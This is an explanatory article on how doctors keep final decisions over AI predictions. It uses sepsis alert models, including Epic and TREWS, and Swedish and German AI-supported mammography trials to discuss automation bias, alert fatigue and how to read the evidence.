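# Doctors, AI predictions and the final decision in medicine

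## What it means for a doctor to keep the final decision

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate a patient's risk of illness, mark suspicious areas on scans, and propose diagnoses and treatments. In the 1970s, researchers were already writing programs to help doctors diagnose infections and glaucoma. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved its first AI tool, an automated reader of cervical smears, in 1995. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) reports that by October 2023 the FDA had approved, authorised or cleared 694 AI devices, 77% of them for radiology. The usual understanding is that a doctor makes the final decision on what the software proposes. How much this protects the patient depends on what the doctor can see and still change when the output arrives.

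In an invented case, a 66-year-old woman has a chest X-ray after coughing for two months. When the radiologist opens the image, a model has already drawn a box around a pale spot in her right lung and labelled it with a 32% chance of cancer. The radiologist may recognise the spot as the end of a rib and delete the box. Or an X-ray from nine years ago may show the spot at the same size, which makes a scar far more likely than a tumour and 32% much too high. Or the radiologist may share the suspicion and recommend a CT scan, which gives a more detailed picture. The report then goes to the woman's own doctor, who knows that she had pneumonia in the spring and may prefer to repeat the X-ray in six weeks, and the woman herself may not want the scan.

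Neither doctor chose the score at which a box appears or which images go through the software. The manufacturer or the hospital had already made those decisions. An AI output that looks like any other entry in the record is also hard to overrule, because the doctor may not know that there is an output to question. Daneshvar and colleagues write that most physicians have no clear understanding of where AI is already used in their own practices and health systems.

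Final authority is both the power and the duty of a named clinician to accept, change or reject what a model proposes before it affects the patient. A radiologist who must sign 150 reports before lunch has the duty but perhaps little of the power, because there is so little time to review each one. Decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. This includes software that draws a box on a patient's X-ray, but not software that forecasts next week's demand for beds. A human in the loop means that a model's output takes effect only after a person has reviewed it. This is a weaker condition than final authority, since the reviewer could be a technician who can only confirm the output.

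### Four places to put the model

The woman's radiologist saw the box before forming any opinion. When doctors see a model's advice before judging a case themselves, they still control the conclusion but not their first impression. This arrangement is appealing largely because it is quick, but it also steers attention. The radiologist can still search the rest of both lungs, but now starts from the box. A brief from AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns of functional fixedness, a difficulty in thinking past the most obvious solution. Once a plausible diagnosis is on the screen, clinicians may give less thought to rarer ones.

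The clinic could instead hide the box until the radiologist has written down a reading. The doctor then controls both the first opinion and the response to any disagreement with the model. Each disagreement is visible, and someone has to settle it. This takes more time, because every image gets a full human reading first. Doctors may also hold too firmly to their first reading, as people tend to favour whatever fits the view they already hold.

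Vaishya and Vaish (2026), two orthopaedic surgeons in New Delhi, argue in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* that trainees should reason alone before seeing the AI's recommendation, then compare it with their own judgement, criticise it and only then decide. They warn that a trainee who always starts from the model's answer may become very good at verifying answers without learning how to produce one.

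A model can also rank or filter cases. Suppose 200 X-rays are waiting on Monday morning and the software sorts them by score. The woman's image moves up to ninth place. With a low score, it might have been number 170 and waited until Wednesday. When a model ranks cases, the doctor still decides how to read every image but not how long each one waits, so the model's output affects the patient before any clinician has reviewed it. When a model filters cases, the radiologist reads only the images that score above a cut-off and has full control over those readings. No radiologist sees the images below the cut-off, so no doctor makes a decision about them.

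Finally, a system can use deferral, which means it settles some cases itself and passes the rest to a clinician. For example, the software might issue a "normal" report on every X-ray that scores under 2% and send the others to radiologists. Patients who score under 2% get AI alone, meaning that the model's output is the decision and no clinician changes it. Doctors keep final authority over the deferred cases. For the rest, they can at most help set the 2% threshold and check a sample afterwards. This gives them some control over the policy but not over each case, so a patient whose tumour scored 1.5% would get a normal report before any doctor saw the X-ray.

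### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Under any of these arrangements, the difficulty of the doctor's job depends on how often the model misses disease and how often it flags healthy patients. The example below uses an invented model and 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
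| Model does not flag the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags (40 out of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag (855 out of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease (40 out of 135, or about 30%).

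The doctor works with the flags, so the 30% figure shapes their daily experience. Seven in ten flags are false alarms, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity both sound respectable. A doctor who dismissed every flag would be right in 70% of cases but would send 40 sick people home.

Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, or how common the disease is among the patients being tested. In a screening clinic where only 10 in 1,000 patients are sick, the same model flags 8 of them along with 99 healthy people, and the predictive value falls to about 7%. On a specialist ward where 200 in 1,000 are sick, it flags 160 of them and 80 healthy people, for a predictive value of about 67%. A doctor who moves from the ward to the clinic and trusts the flags as much as before will order many needless tests.

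Whoever sets the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. If the score that triggers a flag is raised, the model might catch 30 of the 50 sick people in the original 1,000 patients while flagging only 19 healthy ones. About six in ten flags would then be correct, which would please the doctors, but the model would miss 20 sick patients instead of 10.

The table also shows what a doctor's review could add. A perfect reviewer would closely check the 135 people the software flagged and dismiss the 95 false alarms. To find the 10 missed patients, the reviewer would also have to closely check the other 865 people, which is often the work the hospital bought the software to reduce.

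### How people err with automation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can lead to two kinds of mistake, which fall in different cells of the table. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as ordering a biopsy for one of the 95 healthy people the machine flagged. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, such as reassuring one of the 10 sick people it did not flag.

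An override is a clinician's decision not to follow the model's output, whether or not that decision is right. A hospital learns little from counting overrides, because the count combines overrides of the 95 false alarms, which spare patients a procedure, with overrides of the 40 correct flags, which leave a disease untreated. Hospitals want appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians follow the model when it is right and resist it when it is wrong.

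Deskilling happens when a clinician loses an ability through using a tool that does the task. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses proficiency, or just confidence, in reading images without the software. Never-skilling happens when a trainee doesn't acquire the ability because the tool was there from the start. Both affect a doctor's final authority, because a doctor who lacks a skill can't use it to overrule a model.

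Most of these ideas are older than medical AI and come from research on aircraft, ships and factories. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its automated navigation system failed and the ship drifted off course for a day or more without the crew stepping in. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, refusing to trust automated controllers and losing the benefit of them. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call the first failure "misuse", meaning overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. They call the second "disuse", meaning neglect of automation that could have helped. "Use" is their term for the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off.

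They observed that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored the base rate when they chose between too many warnings and too few. The 7% case above is an example. It is quite predictable that a doctor who has seen about twelve false alarms for every true one would stop reading the warnings.

Parasuraman and Riley used a fourth term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects human performance. The operator's role then becomes whatever the machine leaves over. Something like this may be happening to doctors. AHRQ describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer of AI outputs, a "final filter" who accepts, rejects or revises them. It also notes that people monitor a highly reliable system less closely over time, and so tend to miss its few errors. Time pressure makes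 this worse. But a tool saves a doctor effort partly by letting the doctor check less, so closer checking would reduce that saving.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must maintain their ability to fly by hand and must keep checking whether automated outputs are plausible. Vaishya and Vaish want surgical training to copy this with regular "AI-off" assessments. The comparison with aviation is limited, because a pilot who trusts a faulty instrument often finds out within the hour, while a doctor who wrongly dismisses an AI's flag may find out two years later or never, and so has much less to learn from.

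### The professional bodies' position

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning and decisions. This is the first of ten recommendations that Daneshvar and colleagues drew up for the college in 2024. The college prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for software used in clinical decisions, and it wants physicians to be able to use their knowledge and discretion to override any default that an AI tool sets. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), a newer ACP paper keeps this position and emphasises independent clinical judgement and preventing deskilling.

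The American Medical Association (AMA), the national association of US doctors, announced that it had adopted policies at its annual meeting in June 2026 under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that delegates also told the association to press for laws on systems that act with little or no human involvement. These laws would require the systems to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. The AMA's October framework for AI agents is a little more open. Under it, a system could in principle earn clinical authority, as Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. The AMA is firmer on licences. In the title of a November 2026 article, it asks who can be licensed as a physician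 and answers, "Not AI".

One reason for leaving the final decision to doctors is that they know the patient. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said in the June announcement that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician "who understands their individual needs". In the X-ray case, this is the doctor who remembers the pneumonia. The ACP likewise holds that a physician's training and observations must stay central to care, though it grants that AI tools may sometimes outperform clinicians.

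Keeping the final decision also means being accountable for it. Vaishya and Vaish write that if a model recommends an inappropriate operation and the surgeon performs it, the surgeon remains responsible for that decision. Some laws now require oversight of the model.

The bodies also expect doctors to catch errors. Daneshvar and colleagues argue that incomplete or flawed data produce flawed outputs, which can mislead a physician into a dangerous decision, so physicians should not hand too much decision-making power to the software. But the same paper reports that experts over-rely on automated systems as readily as beginners do, and that training mostly fails to change this. By the college's own evidence, then, the safeguard it relies on is unreliable. The paper offers little beyond a call for balance and a request that people stop describing software in human terms, because such language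 may lead them to trust it too much.

Whyte made the case more bluntly in August, when he asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a large language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many patients would presumably say no, but their preference doesn't show whether a doctor's review makes the treatment better. Owens (2026) quotes Whyte in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* alongside an opposing article in the medical journal *JAMA*, which argues that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

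If a doctor's knowledge of the patient and ability to catch errors improve results, patients whose doctor reviews the model's output should fare better than patients who get the output alone, and researchers can measure whether they do. Accountability is a reason that does not depend on better results, since a patient may want a named person to answer for a decision even if that person's review changed nothing. Still, this accountability is weak if the doctor had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

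## Sepsis alerts that doctors are free to ignore

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which an infection and the body's inflammatory response to it damage the organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and mortality rises by about 4% with each hour that treatment is delayed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Once doctors recognise sepsis, they take blood cultures and give antibiotics and fluids, but recognising it is harder because a fast pulse, fever and confusion can have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, says that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards, but "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear".

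### From vital signs to an alert

Nurses enter a patient's temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure into the electronic record, and the laboratory adds blood results. A sepsis model combines these with other data, such as age and diagnoses, into one risk score. The most widely used models in the US come from Epic Systems, whose record software runs in more than half of the country's hospitals and health systems. Epic's model produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. The first version, released in 2018, was a form of logistic regression, which gives each entry a fixed weight and turns the weighted sum into a score.

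The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. Suppose the threshold is 6. A patient scores 4 at 2:00. At 2:30 a nurse records a lower blood pressure, and the score rises to 5. At 3:00 the laboratory reports a raised lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen. The score rises to 7, and an alert appears.

After a sepsis alert appears, nothing more happens unless someone responds. A doctor may examine the patient, decide the alert is wrong and override it, or may never open it. The patient gets the same care in both cases, but only the doctor who overrides the alert has used their authority to make the final decision.

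### The first Epic model and its successor

Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's model before outside researchers had tested it properly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan's academic hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7% of stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it flagged 18% of all stays.

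The Epic model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Singh, who worked on the study, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way can score well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when Michigan researchers later used only data from before patients had tests or treatment.

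Epic disputes the conclusion hospitals drew from this. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, the company says studies in clinical settings found that its model improved outcomes. One randomised study, described below, supports this claim.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics,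 a lactate test or a culture, so its scores are often useful before a doctor has acted. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

This result leaves out some septic patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is back, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of the septic patients from the test. The definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no doctor recognised would not count as a case. An alert would matter most for these unrecognised patients, but the study can't show how the model does on them.

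### How many alerts for each true case

The figures from the four systems show what doctors have to deal with even when they use the better model. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues measured prevalence, sensitivity and specificity at two of the sites, and the table applies those figures to 1,000 patients.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University |
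|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 41 | 64 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% |
| Septic patients flagged | 25 | 38 |
| Septic patients missed | 16 | 26 |
| Other patients flagged | 163 | 112 |
| Flagged patients per true case | about 8 | about 4 |

With prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the number of patients flagged for each true case caught is 1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p × s). Because p is small, a change of a few percentage points in specificity has a large effect on this number. At Michigan, the alert flagged 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or about 163 people, and 60% of the 41 with it, or about 25.

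This calculation counts each patient once, but the model produces a score every 15 minutes, and the same patient can cross the threshold many times. If an alert only counts as correct when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff at the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a similar drop in the share of correct alerts elsewhere. The new model's alerts were correct 14.5% of the time when counted by hospital stay but about 4% of the time when counted by individual prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for, say, eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

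If a doctor spends five minutes on each alert, then at 35 alerts per case it takes almost three hours to find one patient who is about to develop sepsis. Even at the more favorable rate in the table, there is about a one in four chance that a doctor at Michigan would check ten flagged patients in a row and find none with sepsis.

Some of the correct alerts also flag sepsis that doctors have already recognized. In the 2021 study, only 183 of the septic patients whom the first Epic model caught had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays to find them, or 38 for each patient whose care the alert might have changed.

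Staff who receive too many unhelpful alerts stop attending to them, including the correct ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its Epic alerts after nurses complained of being overwhelmed, EHRIntelligence reports. Across 24 hospitals, the number of alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. At Yale, the first Epic model fired more than 140,000 times in ten months of 2023 and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts, according to *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* by AgileMD, which sells a competing product. Some staff may also have acted on an alert without clicking on it, but 13% is low enough that it seems likely they ignored many of the alerts.

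Adding more to a sepsis alert doesn't necessarily help. In *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* (2025), researchers attached a short lesson for nurses to an alert. The alert fired over 30,000 times, but nurses opened the lesson 30 times.

A higher threshold would trigger fewer alerts but miss more cases, and the model in the table already misses 40%. One hospital also can't copy another's threshold, because the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

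### Asking the clinician for an answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins set the alert threshold for their Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) separately at each hospital, aiming to catch 80% of past sepsis cases, and trained staff before switching the alerts on. The alert is an icon in the clinician's patient list, not a pop-up that interrupts other work. Clicking on it opens a page showing the factors behind the alert and the state of the patient's treatment. The clinician can then record whether the patient has sepsis, but isn't required to.

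Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years. TREWS, a sepsis alert system, flagged 6.7% of the encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians responded to 89% of its alerts, most within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they responded to. They had typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts from earlier systems. The higher response rate was probably in part because TREWS sent fewer alerts and more of them were right.

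But clinicians who answered the alerts did not always judge them correctly. They confirmed the alerts for only 71% of the patients whom the researchers later classified as having sepsis. The researchers then applied a stricter test, counting only septic patients whose alerts were answered within three hours and who needed antibiotics for at least four days, or took them until death or transfer. Clinicians had dismissed the alerts for 712 of these 2,463 patients.

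Some of those dismissals may have been reasonable, since the question was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment and the illness may have developed later, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for younger patients, for patients without the usual symptoms, and during evening and night shifts. A hospital would most want a second opinion from software when cases are unusual or staff are tired. The clinicians were completely free to override the alerts, and in a good number of cases they seem to have dismissed a correct one. This failure of control is disuse of the software, the opposite of the automation bias that people usually worry about when doctors work with AI.

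Clinicians may also have accepted some false alerts. They confirmed 10,644 alerts, but only 5,388 of those patients met the researchers' criteria for sepsis. The criteria may have missed real cases, or the alerts may have led clinicians to see sepsis that wasn't there. Henry and colleagues didn't measure unnecessary antibiotic use, so their data can't show how often each happened. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers stood to earn money from TREWS through a company, Bayesian Health.

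### Why the TREWS death figures do not settle the matter

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a study by Adams and colleagues (2022) in which TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals. The analysis covered the 6,877 septic patients whom the system flagged before they had antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, Adams and colleagues found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

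Every patient compared in this study had an alert. The groups differed in how clinicians responded, which nobody assigned at random. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) nevertheless calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality.

Comparing death rates between patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed and other patients could mislead. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have sepsis, and confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Half the patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and half have a confusing picture and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 400 of the obvious cases and 200 of the confusing ones. Of the 600 confirmed patients, 80 die, or 13.3%. Of the other 400, 70 die, or 17.5%. The death rate is more than four points lower in the confirmed group only because that group has a larger share of obvious cases.

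Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity and symptoms, which removes this problem as far as the record captures it, but they couldn't adjust for what a doctor sees at the bedside and nobody writes down. Prompt confirmation may also be more common on well-staffed wards, where patients do better for other reasons. And a doctor who confirms an alert within the hour might have ordered antibiotics just as quickly without it. The finding is compatible with TREWS saving either many lives or few.

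### Randomised trials

A fairer test compares patients whose doctors can see the alerts with similar patients whose doctors can't. Two fairly small randomised studies, both described in the same 2026 review, did this in emergency care. In a US study of 598 patients with sepsis, an alert to doctors combined with a notice to pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following month (24.1 against 22.5). ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* explains that this study tested Epic's model, so a model with poor discrimination may still help when the right people respond to it. Involving pharmacists may have helped as much as the model's score did. In the other study, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of septic patients treated within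 an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time fell by only four minutes.

The largest trial, SCREEN (2025), tested a much simpler tool. Arabi and colleagues used an alert at five Saudi hospitals that fired when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The alerts ran silently on every ward at first, and the researchers chose at random when each ward's alerts became visible. Nurses and physicians were then expected to acknowledge them and record a response, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Physicians acknowledged alerts for 72% of the patients who triggered them.

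Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days when alerts were visible and 3.1% when they were silent, according to Critical Care Reviews. After adjustment for time and differences between wards, visible alerts were associated with a lower risk of death (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Some adjustment was clearly necessary because wards switched to visible alerts as the pandemic went on, and 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2% in the silent-alert group. But the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model being right. Patients in the visible-alert group also had more *C. difficile* infections, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, and more of them started dialysis.

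Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 septic patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, but the confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18, so the alerts could have prevented many deaths or caused some. Antibiotics arrived about five minutes sooner on average. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening. A broader review of emergency departments, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), found a similar reduction in deaths, with a risk ratio of 0.81 and a much narrower interval. It drew on more studies, but the narrower interval does not make the estimate reliable if those studies share the weakness of the TREWS comparison.

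In some hospitals, the warning now bypasses the ward doctor. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system in which a high score on Epic's Deterioration Index, a general measure of worsening illness, automatically triggers a call to the hospital's rapid response team. Call-outs rose and inpatient deaths fell after the system was introduced, although the study was not a randomised trial and did not look at sepsis in particular. The response team still decides how to treat the patient, but the warning no longer depends on a busy ward doctor opening it.

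## Breast screening in Sweden with AI as part of the reading

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every image, so a programme that adds software can also remove a reader, whereas a ward doctor usually answers a sepsis alert alone. Women without symptoms have these images, called mammograms (X-rays of the breast), every two or three years. Fewer than 1% show cancer, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. European guidelines still recommend two readers, but several countries have too few breast radiologists to keep this up, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* points out.

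### Double reading and the consensus meeting

In double reading, two radiologists judge the same images separately. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to what British programmes call arbitration and Swedish and German ones call a consensus meeting or conference. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version. A case goes to a conference if either reader finds it suspicious, and both readers discuss it there with a head radiologist. If they still find it suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Of every 1,000 women in the study's data, about 118 had their images discussed at a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

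The conference is necessary because a second reader raises more false alarms as well as finding more cancers. If each reader wrongly suspects cancer in 6% of healthy women, and their errors are independent, at least one reader will flag almost 12% of healthy women. Without a conference, the programme would have to recall them all.

Double reading found about 70% to 72% of breast cancers in German screening between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Most of the cancers it misses are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening round. Some grow quickly and were not visible at screening, while others were visible but both readers overlooked them.

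### How much a second reader adds

Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and two readers each miss 20 of them. If the readers' errors are independent, the second reader will miss 20% of the 20 cancers the first missed, so together they miss 4. If they both miss the same 20 cancers, the second reader finds no additional cancers. Most real pairs fall between these two cases. If m is the share that each reader misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is m² + r × m(1 − m). With m at 20% and r at 0.5, the pair misses 12 cancers.

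The correlation often comes from the images themselves. Suppose dense tissue hides 10 of the 100 cancers from any radiologist, and each reader also misses 10 of the other 90 through tiredness or haste. Two readers together then miss about 11 cancers, and a third would only reduce this to about 10. To find more, the programme would need a reader that can detect some of the 10 cancers hidden from radiologists.

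Software could partly serve as an independent reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's system analysed British mammograms, it detected 25% of the interval cancers, which by definition the human readers had not found. But software is not fully independent of radiologists, since developers train it partly on radiologists' reports and annotations. Any independence it does have can also be lost if the radiologist sees its result before forming an opinion.

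### The MASAI procedure

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Once a woman's images were in the system, a computer randomly assigned them to either standard double reading or reading with AI. The woman and the radiographer who took the images did not know which group she was in, but the radiologists did. Each of the sixteen radiologists rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

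In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The manufacturer had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading and switched them on.

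The program gave an extra label, 10H, to the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with this label unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could also refer any difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The program could not recall anyone or issue a normal result.

Radiologists saw the score first by design, and Hernström and colleagues call the intended effect a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring images and common among high-scoring ones should raise fewer false alarms on the former and look harder at the latter. This is reasonable as long as the scores are good. But if the program gives a low score to an image that shows cancer, the only radiologist who reads it has a reason to expect nothing and is therefore more likely to miss the cancer too.

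Only 7.2% of examinations received a score of 10, rather than the planned 10%, so more than 90% of women in the AI group had a single reader.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

The radiologists using AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, or 6.4 per 1,000. Standard double reading found 262 among 52,872, or 5.0 per 1,000. Detection was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without it, but the number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 and 765.

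Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 against 109,692). The reduction in hours was probably smaller, because most of the avoided readings were second readings of low-risk images, which radiologists tend to read quickly.

The 10H cases are the best evidence that the radiologists were still making their own decisions. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with this label, so they rejected about 400 of the program's strongest warnings despite the instruction to act on them. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it matters for radiologists to have the final decision. If the program had recalled all 655 women, the number of false alarms could have risen by about half. Some of the women the radiologists did not recall may have had cancer.

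*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gap later widened because radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it more. They may be right, but chance could easily produce a change of this size, and automation bias also develops through growing trust.

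Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists' and software's readings more independent. Radiologists did not see the software's results during their own readings, and any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers in this study than two radiologists did, a much smaller gain than MASAI's. Hernström and colleagues think the difference could come from the software or from letting radiologists see its scores and marks as they read. If the second explanation is right, AI may help more when radiologists can see its results as they read than when it is used as an independent second reader.

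### The final results

Finding more cancers at screening is only useful if it prevents harm later, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over about two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in the *Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results cover all but 19 of the 105,934 women randomised.

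| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 20 mm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). It held across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

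More than two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity with AI came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest came from having fewer interval cancers. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%. Sensitivity counts a cancer that would never have harmed the woman the same as one that would have killed her.

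### Why "12% fewer interval cancers" says too much

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. This design suits a method that mainly offers some other benefit, in this case less work for radiologists. The MASAI researchers chose a margin of 20%, so they would accept AI if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers from 1.76 per 1,000 to more than about 2.11.

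The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so AI passed. Showing that AI reduces interval cancers would have required an upper end below 1. The trial's data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least as large as the observed 12% would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

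The best single estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but that is a difference of about 11 women. The trial also met its margin only narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.21, past the margin. The estimate still favours AI reading, so this is no reason to think it unsafe. But even a trial of more than 100,000 women can establish little about an event that happens to fewer than 2 in 1,000 of them.

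The sensitivity result and the reduced workload support using AI. The interval cancer result supports only the weaker claim that one reader with AI is unlikely to be much worse than two readers without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, goes further. It notes that the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not significant but adds that the data confirm the role of AI in the future of screening.

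### A warning after the radiologist's own reading

The German study, PRAIM, used the software at a different point in the process. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination. A program called Vara tagged a little over half of all examinations as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. An alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged such an examination unsuspicious. It showed where the suspicious area was and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

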